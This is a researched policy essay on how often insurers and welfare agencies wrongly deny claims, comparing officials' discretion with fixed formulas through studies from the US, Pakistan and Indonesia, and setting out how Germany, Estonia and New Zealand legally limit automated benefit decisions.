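Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) gives an overturn rate, the share of appealed denials that are reversed, of 82 percent for Medicare Advantage. The American Hospital Association's news item *KFF* (2025) gives a matching figure for 2023, when patients and their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of refused prior authorization requests and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 percent of the appealed refusals. The rates barely changed in 2024, when insurers refused 4.1 million requests, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers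 Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The 2025 figures below come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

| | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 11.7% | 81.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, largest insurers, 2025 | no figure | 67% |
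| Medicaid managed care, largest insurers, 2025 | no figure | 47% |
| Subsidised marketplace plans, largest insurers, 2025 | no figure | 43% |
| Subsidised marketplace plans, bills after treatment, 2024 | under 1% | 34% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% |

All the rows except the one for bills concern prior authorization. The drop from 80.7 to 67 percent in Medicare Advantage may not be real. The 2025 figure covers only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, and KFF weighted it by enrolment, so two insurers of the same size count equally even if one received many more appeals.

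If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's public quality rating. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that insurers may therefore prefer to reverse the denial themselves. But reversal rates vary by type of care. In June 2024, insurers reversed 95 percent of appealed denials for skilled nursing facilities, 43 percent for inpatient rehabilitation and 36 percent for long-term care hospitals, according to the HHS inspector general's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*.

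### Why 80 percent could mean 8 or 98

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials. Patients appeal 100 of them, and the insurer reverses 80. Assume for now that every appeal reaches the right answer, so 80 of the appealed denials were wrong and 20 were right. Nobody has looked at the other 900. If all of those were right, 80 of the 1,000 denials were wrong, or 8 percent. If all 900 were wrong, the total is 980, or 98 percent. In general:

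```
share of wrong denials = a × r + (1 − a) × u
```

The share of all denials that were wrong is ar + (1 − a)u, where a is the share appealed, r is the overturn rate and u is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. This counts an appealed denial as wrong only if it was overturned. With a = 0.1 and r = 0.8, the share is 0.08 + 0.9u, which ranges from 8 to 98 percent as u goes from 0 to 1. The 2024 figures for Medicare Advantage give a range of 9 to 98 percent.

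People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal. If unappealed denials are wrong no more often than appealed ones, u is at most 0.8 and the upper limit falls to 80 percent. The range is still huge, and the assumption fails if the people with good cases are too ill to appeal. The lower limit may also be too high, because some appeals succeed when the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time, and in those cases the insurer may have been right to refuse the original request. The families suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict mistakenly treated an overturn rate as an error rate, but it would be just as wrong for an insurer to cite its low number of appeals as proof of accuracy.

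### Checking denials at random

To estimate u, independent experts can decide a random sample of the unappealed denials again. If they examine 200 of the 900 and find 20 wrong, u is about 10 percent. The insurer then made about 80 + 90 = 170 wrongful denials, or 17 percent of its denials. With a 95 percent margin of error, the range shrinks from 8–98 percent to roughly 13–21 percent.

For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) drew a random sample of 250 requests that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had denied during one week in June 2019. The sample included denials that nobody had appealed, and OIG dropped cases that didn't fit the study. Coding experts checked the files against Medicare's rules, and doctors judged medical necessity where it mattered. OIG estimated that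 13.3 percent of the denied requests met the rules, with a margin of error from 8.9 to 19.3 percent. The overturn rate on appeal in Medicare Advantage that year was above 80 percent, so using it as the error rate would have overstated errors by a factor of about six.

Yet the low figure is not very reassuring, because nearly four in five of the wrongful denials were still in place after three months. Only 2.8 percent of all denials were both wrong and reversed in that time.

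"Wrong" here means that traditional Medicare would probably have paid. Insurers often refused because of their own criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before an MRI scan, and the inspector general could not tell whether Medicare's guidance allowed such criteria. Rules that took effect for 2024 tie insurers more closely to Medicare's criteria, so the share of denials that were wrong may have changed since.

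American unemployment offices must audit samples of both paid and denied claims every year. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) tells states how to complete them. The department uses the denied claims to check whether state systems work properly, according to *Workers Denied* (2025), a guide from the workers' rights group NELP. The *Supporting Statement Part B* for the audit programme divides denials by type, so states sample denials over past earnings separately from those over how a job ended. A mistake in the earnings calculation should then be easier to see than if all denials were averaged together.

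### Who appeals, and what it costs them

Many people don't know that they can appeal a denial. In a 2023 survey reported by KFF, only 40 percent of insured adults believed they had a legal right to take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51 percent were unsure. Awareness was higher among people with Medicare (58 percent) than among those with Medicaid (45 percent) or marketplace plans (34 percent). Only one in ten people who had a problem with their insurance in the previous year filed a formal appeal.

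Appeal rates also vary by insurer and by treatment. KFF found that in 2024, patients and doctors appealed 1.6 percent of Kaiser's Medicare Advantage denials and 19.9 percent of CVS's. They appealed 36 percent of denials for long-term care hospitals but only 18 percent for skilled nursing facilities, where they almost always won. Medicare Advantage insurers report only the total appeals for each contract, so the data don't show whether poor or very ill patients appeal less often.

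The main harm to patients is delay. Refusals delayed post-hospital care by five to six days on average, and many patients pay a daily charge while they wait in hospital. The inspector general's 2022 audit included the case of an 81-year-old with cancer of the womb whose doctor needed a scan to see how far it had spread. She got the scan five weeks late, after an appeal, although the first request had contained enough evidence.

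Suppliers may not find small claims worth appealing. In another of the audit's cases, an insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. If an appeal takes $100 of a supplier's staff time and succeeds four times in five, it brings in about $90 on average, less than it costs. A fall would cost far more than $112, but the patient would bear most of the harm.

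Stanford Health Policy expects AI to make appeals less work by drafting them and identifying the denials most likely to be overturned. Confusing denial letters now discourage people from appealing, and AI could make those clearer too. If this works, more people with weaker or smaller cases will probably appeal, so the overturn rate could drop even if insurers deny the same requests as before.

### Mistakes that nobody contests

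Wrongful approvals rarely reach an appeal, since the person who receives the money has no reason to complain and usually can't tell that the office made a mistake. The taxpayers or policyholders who pay for it are never notified. Unemployment offices find such mistakes mainly by looking for them. Raderman and McCabe (2025), in *Separation anxiety*, put the rate of improper payments in state unemployment insurance at 15.9 percent in 2024, or about $6 billion. The rate is this high partly because agencies often have to pay before they can verify eligibility.

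An office that learns about its mistakes only from appeals will gradually become more lenient, because it hears only about claims it should have paid. Auditing only payments will make it stricter, since those audits find only claims it should have refused. The office needs to check random samples of both paid and denied claims.

Undiscovered mistakes do more damage in software because it repeats them for every similar claim. A human reviewer who overlooks a document, as happened with a cancer patient's radiation treatment in the 2022 audit, leaves one bill unpaid. One insurer's system was supposed to send bills from providers with several taxpayer numbers to a person, who would choose the right one. Because of a programming error, the system chose the number itself. It chose the wrong one for a physical therapist, who then appeared to be outside the insurer's network, and it refused a $108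 bill. The insurer found the error only because the auditors asked for the file, and it told them that the same error might have affected 163 other bills.

Appeals alone can take a long time to expose a software fault that causes wrongful refusals. If 1 percent of the people affected appeal, and staff trace one appeal in 20 to the software and settle the others individually, each wrongful refusal has a 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000, chance of leading to a repair. On average, the software will then wrongly refuse about 2,000 claims before anyone corrects it. If staff traced every successful appeal to its cause, the average would fall to about 100. They would still have to find the earlier claimants and reopen their cases, because most of those people will have accepted the refusal.

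## What discretion costs and what it buys

Officials' mistakes are more scattered than those of a faulty program, because two officials may disagree about the same file. A formula removes that disagreement, but it can also remove an official who knew the claimant's circumstances or helped with the form. Economists have measured these gains and losses by comparing similar people whose claims went to different officials or who lived under different systems.

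### One insurer's noise audit

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave staff at an insurance company identical cases to test how much their judgements varied. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Noisy Business of the Law and Insurance Claims* (2019) reports that one test involved 50 underwriters, who set the price of policies. Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein published the results in their 2021 book *Noise*. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021) gives the median difference as 55 percent between two underwriters' prices and 43 percent between two claims adjusters' payouts. Each difference is a percentage of the pair's average, so a typical pair of adjusters might value the same claim at 7,850 and 12,150. When Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 senior executives how much they expected expert judgements to vary, the median answer was 10 percent.

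The audit covers a single company, and Kahneman has given different numbers for it. He put the adjusters' figure at about 58 percent in an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019). The audit also measures only disagreement, so it doesn't show which payout was right. A claimant who gets 7,850 cannot know that another adjuster would have paid 12,150, so this kind of unfairness rarely leads to an appeal.

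An insurer can reduce noise without a formula by averaging several independent judgements. Averaging n independent estimates divides their standard deviation by the square root of n, so Kahneman was slightly too optimistic when he said that using 12 underwriters would eliminate the noise and leave only the bias. If adjusters' figures follow a bell curve, a median difference of 43 percent implies a standard deviation of about 45 percent, or 4,500 on a claim of 10,000. Averaging four adjusters' figures would reduce that to 2,250, and averaging 12 would reduce it to about 1,300. But four adjusters cost four times as much as one, which may be worth paying for a house fire but probably not for a cracked windscreen.

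### The luck of the examiner

The US Social Security Administration has unintentionally run a much larger test. In most of the state offices that assess disability claims, a computer assigns each new file to the next available examiner, so strict and lenient examiners receive similar applicants. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2013) used this to study 2.2 million applications that about 8,700 examiners decided in 2005 and 2006. Examiners' initial approval rates ranged from 17 to 64 percent, excluding the strictest and most lenient 1 percent. Some of that spread came from differences in caseloads, and adjusting for age, type of impairment, past earnings and similar facts reduced the standard deviation from 10 percentage points to 6.

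Many of the people refused at first won later, so Maestas and colleagues checked who was receiving benefits four to six years after the first decision. Their estimates amount to a simple formula:

```
chance of eventually getting benefits = 0.57 + 0.23 × examiner's approval rate
```

An applicant would have had an 80 percent chance of eventually being approved if the examiner approved everybody, and still a 57 percent chance if the examiner refused everybody, because of appeals and new applications. The final outcome therefore depended on the examiner for 23 percent of applicants. At the first decision, before any appeals, it depended on the examiner for 60 percent.

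These figures compare unusually strict and unusually lenient examiners. An applicant whose examiner approves 17 percent of claims has a 61 percent chance of eventual approval, and one whose examiner approves 64 percent has a 72 percent chance, a gap of 11 points. If every applicant had gone to an average examiner in the same office, only about 2 percent would have ended up with a different result.

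However, the 2 percent is probably too low, because the method compares only approval rates. Suppose two examiners each approve 36 of the same 100 applicants, with only 20 approved by both. Their rates are identical, yet for 32 applicants the decision depends on which examiner they get. Maestas and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a lenient examiner would approve everyone a strict one would. An audit like Kahneman's does not need this assumption, because several people judge each case.

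### What the draw meant for applicants

The borderline applicants, whose outcome depended on the examiner, were more often young, with low past earnings or a mental illness. Maestas and colleagues estimate that, without benefits, the share of them working two years later would have been 28 percentage points higher and their average earnings $3,781 a year higher. The average benefit in 2010 was $1,129 a month, or about $13,500 a year, so a borderline applicant who was assigned a strict examiner probably lost far more in benefits than they could have gained in earnings. The true gap was smaller than these averages imply, since people with low past earnings get lower benefits. The effect on work ranged from none among the borderline applicants with the most severe impairments to 50 percentage points among those with the least severe.

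A refused applicant can eventually take the case to a judge, and judges are also assigned almost at random. French and Song (2014), in *The Effect of Disability Insurance Receipt on Labor Supply*, found that receiving benefits reduced labour force participation by 26 percentage points three years after the judge's decision. They also found that more than 60 percent of the people whom a judge refused were allowed benefits within 10 years, so for many of them a strict judge delayed benefits rather than preventing them.

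The delay also costs applicants income, because they have to keep their earnings below a fixed limit while they wait. An official audit found that in 2006 the first decision took 131 days on average, while cases that went to a judge took 811 days in total. An applicant with a strict examiner can therefore spend over two years out of work trying to prove a claim that a lenient examiner might have approved within months.

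*The Effect of Disability Insurance Receipt on Mortality* (Black, French and colleagues, 2024) found that receiving benefits raised the chance of dying within 10 years by 2.8 percentage points for borderline applicants, whom a lenient judge would approve and a strict one would deny. For less healthy people, whom most judges would approve, benefits reduced mortality. None of these studies shows which individual verdicts were wrong. An agency that replaced its examiners with a fixed rule would treat similar applicants alike, but it would still have to decide how strict the rule should be.

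### Pakistan takes the forms away from its politicians

Favouritism is a worse problem than noise, because it costs the same people money every time. In 2008 Pakistan started a cash transfer, the Benazir Income Support Program, that paid poor households 3,000 rupees a quarter, or about $10 a month. The government was in a hurry and had no records of who was poor, so it gave each elected official 8,000 forms and asked them to nominate poor households. Half the nominees failed even the few criteria the government could check, such as having no government employee in the family.

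The government then sent teams door to door to list each household's rooms, livestock, appliances and so on. A proxy means test, a formula that estimates income from possessions, turned each list into a poverty score, and households that scored below a national cut-off received the money. The change removed 75 percent of the existing recipients.

Haseeb and Vyborny (2020), in *Data, discretion and institutional capacity*, surveyed about 8,000 households in the home villages of 36 politicians, some who had won their seats and some who had lost. The villages were similar apart from the election result. Before the reform, households in a winner's village were about three times as likely to receive the money as those in a loser's village, and members of the winner's own clan were more than six times as likely. The absolute numbers were small, as only about 1 percent of households in the losers'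 villages received anything. After the reform, the clan's advantage disappeared.

Giving politicians better data on who was poor, while still letting them choose the recipients, would probably not have been enough. Haseeb and Vyborny tested whether politicians had lacked this information by looking at the winners' own villages, where a politician could see which neighbours had land and solid houses. Some of these better-off neighbours received the transfer before the reform, and they were much less likely to receive it afterwards.

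The claim that the reform's benefits were seven times its costs comes from a simulation. Haseeb and Vyborny estimated what households in Punjab province would spend under each system and added up the logarithms of those amounts, so that money counts for more in a poor household. By this measure, an extra 1,200 rupees a month is worth almost four times as much to someone who spends 5,000 as to someone who spends 20,000. In the simulation, choosing recipients by formula made the transfers 15 percent more valuable. The reform cost $52 million, or less than 2 percent of the nearly $4 billion the programme had paid out by 2016, and dividing 15 percent by 2 percent gives a ratio of a little over seven. The ratio relies on predicted spending and leaves out the time that households spent on identity cards and appeals. But the benefits would still have exceeded the costs if the reform had cost several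 times as much.

The reform also made social assistance more popular. The share of people who thought government schemes benefited ordinary citizens rose by 10 percentage points according to the paper's introduction and 13 according to its results. Approval rose among the richest households too, although they had become less likely to receive anything.

Some favouritism may have survived through help with paperwork. A household that qualified still needed a woman with a national identity card, and politicians in Punjab often help people get one. Villagers from outside the winner's clan seemed to keep a small advantage after the reform, but it disappeared once Haseeb and Vyborny accounted for new identity cards. They treat this as suggestive only, and the advantage did not show up clearly in constituencies with close elections. If the advantage was real, politicians were now helping people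 who were entitled to the money. That is a much milder form of favouritism, though the losing candidate's neighbours did not get the same help.

### Indonesian villagers rank their neighbours

Whereas the comparison in Pakistan was between a formula and politicians who had something to gain, *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) compared a formula with selection by neighbours in Indonesia. The researchers ran the experiment with the government in one neighbourhood in each of 640 villages, with about 54 households per neighbourhood on average. Poor households were to receive a single payment of about $3, slightly more than a day's wage.

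The researchers randomly assigned each village one of three methods. In some villages officials used a proxy means test, and in others residents met and ranked every household from richest to poorest. The rest used a hybrid, in which residents' rankings produced a shortlist and officials used the test to select households from it. A survey beforehand had measured each household's consumption, and the researchers counted a household as poor if it consumed less than about $2 per person a day, adjusted for local prices.

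| | Formula | Villagers' ranking | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly included or left out | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Poor households left out | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Very poor households left out | 48% | 47% | 47% |
| Complaints in the comment box, per village | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Neighbourhood heads who called the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
| Cost per village, including residents' time | $153 | $110 | $213 |

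The formula made slightly fewer mistakes, mostly because it was better at telling the fairly poor from people just above the poverty line. For the very poor there was no real difference. Alatas and colleagues also simulated a larger programme that paid about $10 a month. It would have reduced the poverty rate from 33.9 percent to 31.5 percent with the formula and 32.0 percent with the ranking, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment fixed the number of recipients in each village in advance. Without that limit, the formula's lead in accuracy would have been about twice as large. All three methods missed around half of the poor.

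Alatas and colleagues considered several explanations for the villagers' extra mistakes. Village leaders did not steer money to their families. In half of the villages that held meetings, only leaders were invited, and the error rate there was no higher. Leaders and their relatives were less likely to be chosen by a ranking than by the formula. Tiredness played a part. Ranking 75 households takes at least 363 comparisons between pairs, and the first household discussed was 5 to 10 percentage points less likely to be misplaced than those in the second half of the meeting.

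The main reason was that villagers defined "poor" differently from the government. They gave more weight to a household's ability to earn, and they ranked widows as poorer than the widows' consumption implied. Their rankings also matched people's ratings of their own living standards more closely than the formula's rankings did. Many of the "mistakes" counted in the 33 percent are therefore disagreements with the government's definition. Which method was more accurate depends on whether a widow who gets by on savings counts as poor, and a consumption survey can't settle that.

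Residents were also happier with rankings when only the leaders had met. It seems to have been enough for residents to know that local people had made the list, even if they had not taken part themselves.

Discretion worked tolerably well in Indonesia and badly in Pakistan. The Indonesian leaders had to agree on a list with other leaders, while a Pakistani politician filled in 8,000 forms alone. The Pakistani benefit was also much larger. A payment of $10 a month for years can secure a family's loyalty at the next election, whereas $3 is hardly worth a quarrel with the neighbours. Haseeb and Vyborny add that favouritism does more damage where well-connected people are much richer than the rest.

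### Indiana replaces its caseworkers

Officials with no power over who qualifies can still affect who gets benefits by helping people apply. In December 2006 Indiana gave IBM a 10-year contract worth $1.3 billion to process applications for Medicaid, for SNAP food aid and for TANF, which pays cash to poor families with children. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. Until then, each family had dealt with a caseworker who knew its file. Under the new system, software put each task in a queue, and applicants spoke to a different person every time they called.

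Indiana's automated system started in October 2007 and had reached 59 of 92 counties when the state stopped expanding it in January 2009. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) compared those counties with the others, leaving out the two most populous. Enrolment in SNAP, the food aid programme, had moved in parallel in the two groups for 18 years. One year after the switch, enrolment in the automated counties was 15 percent lower for SNAP, 24 percent lower for TANF and 4 percent lower for Medicaid than it would have been without the system.

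The programmes differed mainly because of how often people had to prove they still qualified. TANF families did so every six months and reported income changes in between, while people on Medicaid usually did so once a year. Wu and Meyer checked this by following people who received TANF, SNAP and Medicaid. Over three years, their enrolment fell by 11.5 percent in TANF, 4.2 percent in SNAP and hardly at all in Medicaid.

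The automated system had lost nearly 283,000 documents by early 2009. Operators often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and notices did not tell people what they had done wrong. Wu, in *Welfare Cuts and Well-Being*, calls this a zero-tolerance policy for errors. One woman lost Medicaid and then food aid because she missed an interview while in hospital with terminal cancer, even though she had phoned the call centre to explain. Her case comes from Indiana's lawsuit against IBM, in which the state had an interest in making the company look bad, but the evidence that enrolment fell does not depend on such stories.

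#### Who dropped out

The paperwork affected new applicants and existing recipients differently. New SNAP recipients in the automated counties had incomes 8.9 percent lower than new recipients elsewhere, so the extra paperwork had mostly deterred better-off applicants. People who left SNAP in those counties also had incomes 7.9 percent lower than people who left elsewhere, and were more likely to be disabled, so at renewal the system was removing needier people than usual. Wu and Meyer's explanation is that many first-time applicants have little need for the money and give up when applying is tiresome. By the time of a renewal, more of the people on the rolls are poor or ill, and some of them can't cope with the forms.

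Other evidence supports the first half of that account. A later report by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, also called *Targeting the poor*, describes another Indonesian trial, in which people who thought they qualified had to apply. The recipients were poorer than those selected by a proxy means test, and the administrative cost was lower. An agency that wants to use effort as a filter should therefore ask for it at the first application and make renewals easy. Even then, some very needy people may give up at the start, which an average would not show.

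#### Lost rules or lost help

It is tempting to add Indiana to the case against fixed rules, but the state did not change who was eligible.

| | Who qualified | Who decided | Help with paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | A score replaced an instruction to pick the poor | A formula replaced politicians | Politicians may have gone on helping some people |
| Indonesia | The formula and the villagers used different ideas of poverty | A formula, the villagers or both | Little needed, as households did not apply |
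| Indiana | No change | The state, before and after | A call centre replaced the family's own caseworker |

Indiana's figures therefore measure the combined effect of losing caseworkers and having to use a system that didn't work, and Wu and Meyer cannot separate the two. A well-run call centre would presumably have done less harm. Part of the loss was a loss of discretion, since a caseworker who knew a family could overlook a missing payslip or wait another week for it. Some of those who dropped out may also have been ineligible, so the falls in enrolment are not counts of wrongful denials.

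Indiana ended the contract in December 2009 and brought back local staff, but four years later Medicaid enrolment in the automated counties was still 2 percent lower. SNAP enrolment was 3 percent lower, though that difference could be due to chance, and the gap in TANF enrolment had closed.

### When officials may override the formula

An agency can use a formula but let officials depart from it when a case seems unusual. American criminal courts have tried sentencing rules with and without that freedom. Under a 1984 law, a commission set sentencing ranges that judges had to follow, and sentences varied much less as a result. In 2005 the Supreme Court turned the ranges into recommendations, and the disparity doubled, according to strategy+business.

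Some of the new differences may reflect facts about defendants that the ranges ignored, so they don't show that the judges used their freedom badly. An agency could check its own overrides by giving a sample of the cases to a second official who doesn't know what the first one did. If the second official usually departs from the formula in the same way, the formula probably lacks an exception it should have; otherwise, the overrides are mostly noise. Unlike the call workers in Allegheny County, an official who sees only the facts that went into the score has little to add.

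Indonesia's hybrid reversed the order, with residents meeting first and the formula determining the final result. It cost more than either method alone and was no more accurate than the ranking. Neighbourhood heads preferred it to the pure formula, but residents were hardly more satisfied with it. A meeting seems to win little goodwill if a formula can override its conclusions.

Pakistan allowed exceptions without giving anyone discretion over them. The cut-off was a score of 16.17, but a household that scored between 16.17 and 20 could appeal. It got the money if it met one of several further conditions, such as having a disabled member or someone over 65. By 2014 about 600,000 households had appealed and around 35 percent, or roughly 210,000, had succeeded. Everyone who appealed faced the same test, but households had to start the appeal themselves, and those with a politician in their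 village may have had help doing so.

None of these examples measures what happens when a benefit officer can overrule a score on an ordinary claim, so an agency that plans to allow this would do well to run a trial first.

### Pleading, cut-offs and dignity

Discretion makes claimants work to be believed. Under the old Pakistani system a poor family needed a politician's favour, and an American with a bad back may have to convince an examiner and then a judge while staying out of work. Wu and Meyer list stigma among the reasons eligible people don't apply. Stigma may be worse when claimants have to ask a particular person, or when neighbours discuss who is poorest, as in the Indonesian meetings. The Indonesian residents were more satisfied on average, but the surveys included no question about whether the people at the bottom of the list felt ashamed.

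Fixed rules spare people from having to plead for help, but they also create cut-offs. In Pakistan, a household that scored 16.1 on the checklist received about $120 a year, while one that scored 16.3 received nothing unless an appeal condition applied. What a family said at the door could affect the result only by changing the answers on the checklist. A formula based on possessions works especially badly for people whose circumstances have just worsened. If the main earner in a large house falls ill, the house still counts against the family, even though the neighbours know that no money is coming in.

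In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein discuss seven objections to reducing noise, including its expense and people's wish to be treated with dignity. People want somebody to consider their own circumstances, which may mean accepting some noise. The book also concedes that a crude rule can introduce errors of its own. It still concludes that reducing noise is "a worthy and even an urgent goal", partly because an objection to one method, such as a rigid rule, may not apply to another, such as averaging several opinions.

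That answer works better for insurers than for benefit offices, which can't afford four opinions on each claim. But much of what people want from a hearing doesn't require discretion over the result. The woman in the Indiana hospital needed somebody to write down why she had missed her interview, and Robodebt's debtors needed somebody to look at their payslips. An official can listen, correct the record and then apply the same rule to everyone. This doesn't help people whose records are correct but whom the rule treats badly, such as the family with the large house. They need either an exception in the rule or an official with the power to make one.

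### The people who say no

Officials with discretion have to refuse people in person and take responsibility for it. With a formula, they no longer make the choice, but they often still have to defend the result. Indonesia's national cash transfer of 2005 and 2008, which went to about 19 million households, chose recipients using lists from neighbourhood leaders and a proxy means test. People protested that the wrong families were on the list. Some village leaders resigned rather than defend it, and more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part in the programme.

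The later experiment suggests that a ranking by residents makes the job easier. Neighbourhood heads received an average of 4.3 complaints where the formula had chosen the recipients and 1.7 where residents had. The people handing out the cash also ran into difficulties less often where residents had chosen. Complaints are only a rough sign of strain, and missing out on $3 causes less bitterness than losing a pension would.

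Some call centre workers in Indiana fell so far behind that they recommended refusing applications early to make their figures look timely, and told applicants to reapply or appeal. These workers were assigned individual tasks and weren't responsible for particular families. In Pakistan, the agency sent local staff each household's score and whether it qualified, but kept the formula's weights secret even from most of its own officials. Local staff therefore could not have told a refused family which answer had counted against it.

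## Which decisions the law lets a machine make

Courts will usually hear a complaint about a refusal whether a person or a program issued it. *Case 1* (Zußner and Wang, 2026) describes an imaginary restaurant owner who applies online for a €5,000 pandemic bonus, but the platform blocks her application without giving a reason. Lawyers from Austria, China, Estonia and France all conclude that she could challenge the refusal, and an Austrian court would establish the facts itself and decide whether she should get the money. Countries differ more over whether the program was allowed to refuse her. That can depend on whether the decision involves discretion, whether a general rule can settle it, whether a person really made it, and whether it goes against the claimant.

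### Decisions that involve discretion

Germany has the clearest ban on automating discretion. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue a decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". Discretion here means freedom to choose the outcome, Dworkin's strong sense. An authority has a margin of assessment when the courts only partly review how it applies a legal standard, as with exam marking, much like the umpire's call in Dworkin's example.

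A vague term does not by itself create such a margin, because German courts decide for themselves what most vague terms mean, such as "unreliable" when applied to a trader. Section 35a would therefore not stop a legislature from letting a program apply such a term.

Most German benefit claims fall under a different statute, section 31a of the Social Code's tenth book, which lets an agency decide by machine unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. The agency must also consider relevant facts that the claimant reports, even if the automated process would have missed them. The section does not mention discretion, but a more general rule of German law requires an agency that has discretion to exercise it.

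An environmental dispute in Estonia raised the same issue. People backed by a campaign group challenged many forest felling permits, partly on the ground that AI had made decisions that involved discretion. Katrin Nyman-Metcalf, who wrote the Estonian part of *Case 1*, reports that the Tallinn Administrative Court ruled on two of these cases in December 2022. The court held that the forestry authority was responsible for the legality of a decision and the reasons for it, even if a program had proposed it. The authority had used ordinary electronic tools that left its staff free to decide, so the court did not have to rule on decisions made by a program alone.

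### New Zealand turns "may" into "must"

An agency that wants to automate a discretionary decision can ask the legislature to remove the discretion. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, which pays the country's benefits, did this in 2025 and 2026. The ministry used automated decisions in 33 processes, according to an internal paper it released (Ministry of Social Development, 2025). Its website listed two in October 2025, according to its reply to an information request (Ministry of Social Development, 2025). The ministry had clear statutory authority for only one use, counting some child support payments as income.

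For many other decisions, the Ministry of Social Development relied on a law under which it *may* review a benefit. Its computers started the reviews, asked people for information and stopped the payments of those who did not answer. The ministry's February 2025 *Regulatory Impact Statement* recommended requiring it to review each of these benefits at least once every 52 weeks. If the law says that the ministry *must* suspend a benefit when no answer arrives by the deadline, the suspension involves no discretion.

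Parliament imposed this duty for some benefits in 2025. It passed the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act under urgency on 29 May 2026, as 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reported, and the first parts took effect on 1 July. The Act extends the yearly reviews to more payments, such as the orphan's benefit and childcare subsidies. According to New Zealand Legislation's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, the Act also repeals the list of subjects that automated decisions had been limited to. The ministry can now approve a system to "make any decision" under the laws it administers, and under assistance programmes that no law mentions. The ministry says it won't use generative AI such as ChatGPT.

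The Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), a disclosure statement for Parliament, describes the automated decisions in the first three rows of this table. The last row comes from *Automated Decision-Making for Jobseeker Support reapplications*, a page by Work and Income, the ministry's benefits service.

| Process | What the computer decides | What staff decide |
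|---|---|---|
| Yearly review | Continues the payment if the person confirms their details; suspends it if they don't reply | Any reported change, and some cases with no change in three years |
| Medical review | Accepts a new certificate that shows no change, for two benefits; suspends the payment if none arrives | Whether to allow extra time or require an examination |
| A child turning 18 | Removes the child from the caregiver's benefit if the caregiver doesn't reply | Whether the child is still dependent, if the caregiver replies |
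| Reapplying for Jobseeker Support | Grants the benefit if every condition is met | Everything else, including all refusals |

In the first three processes, an official may judge the case if the person replies. Otherwise, the rule applies. Silence used to help some families, because the ministry assumed that an 18-year-old was still dependent until 31 December unless the caregiver told it otherwise. The ministry gives at least 20 working days' notice where practicable, and cancels most suspended benefits after eight weeks without a reply. This is much milder than Michigan's system, which treated silence as proof of fraud. But someone too ill to open letters can still lose income they are entitled to, because the law makes exceptions for people in hospital but not for everyone who is seriously ill at home.

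#### The standard of May 2026

The ministry's automated decisions must follow its Automated Decision-Making Standard, which the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) published on 7 May. The standard covers any automated decision that could affect a person's entitlement, obligations or sanctions. Before introducing one, the ministry must assess its accuracy and bias. Afterwards, it must tell each person the outcome, who is accountable and how to challenge it. A human must handle any challenge and be able to correct the decision and consider facts that the program did not.

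These safeguards are the same for a suspension as for an approval. The Social Security Act itself gives claimants a little more protection. It allows staff to replace an automated decision with one more favourable to the claimant, and requires that a person always be available to decide instead of the system. The 2026 bill left both provisions in place.

*Updating Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Use in MSD Processes* also records a promise by the Ministry of Social Development not to introduce automation for decisions involving discretion. But the standard permits such automation once the responsible manager has removed, reduced or accepted the legal risks, and the chief executive can approve exceptions to the standard as a whole. New Zealand's limit is mostly a statement of policy, whereas changing Germany's would take an act of parliament. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner supported the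 stronger safeguards but remained concerned about how broad the new power was.

#### NZ$157.9 million

The government expects the whole package of changes to save NZ$157.9 million by mid-2029, more than half of it in the final year. The disclosure statement attributes only about NZ$20.5 million of this to the 2026 Act, all from the new rule for 18-year-olds. The rest comes from other parts of the package, including the 2025 law on yearly reviews.

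CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) objects that a system designed to pay out less is bound to affect who gets paid. The charity argues that disability doesn't fit fixed criteria. It describes a man who spent about a year trying to stop automated notices about job opportunities for his wife, who has dementia. It points out that the ministry decides what counts as a "straightforward" decision and can rewrite that standard. The charity wants no automated decisions on disability payments until the Law Commission has finished a review of automated government decisions and Parliament has enacted the safeguards.

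Its point about the standard is largely right, although the Act now requires the ministry to consult the Human Rights Commission as well as the Privacy Commissioner, and lists seven topics the standard must address. The argument from savings is weaker. Some people should receive less because their incomes have risen, but in its impact statement the ministry expects savings from more suspensions and cancellations as well as from more accurate payments. A single total can't show how many of the people who lose money were still eligible. The ministry could find out by contacting a random sample of the people whose payments it suspended because they didn't reply.

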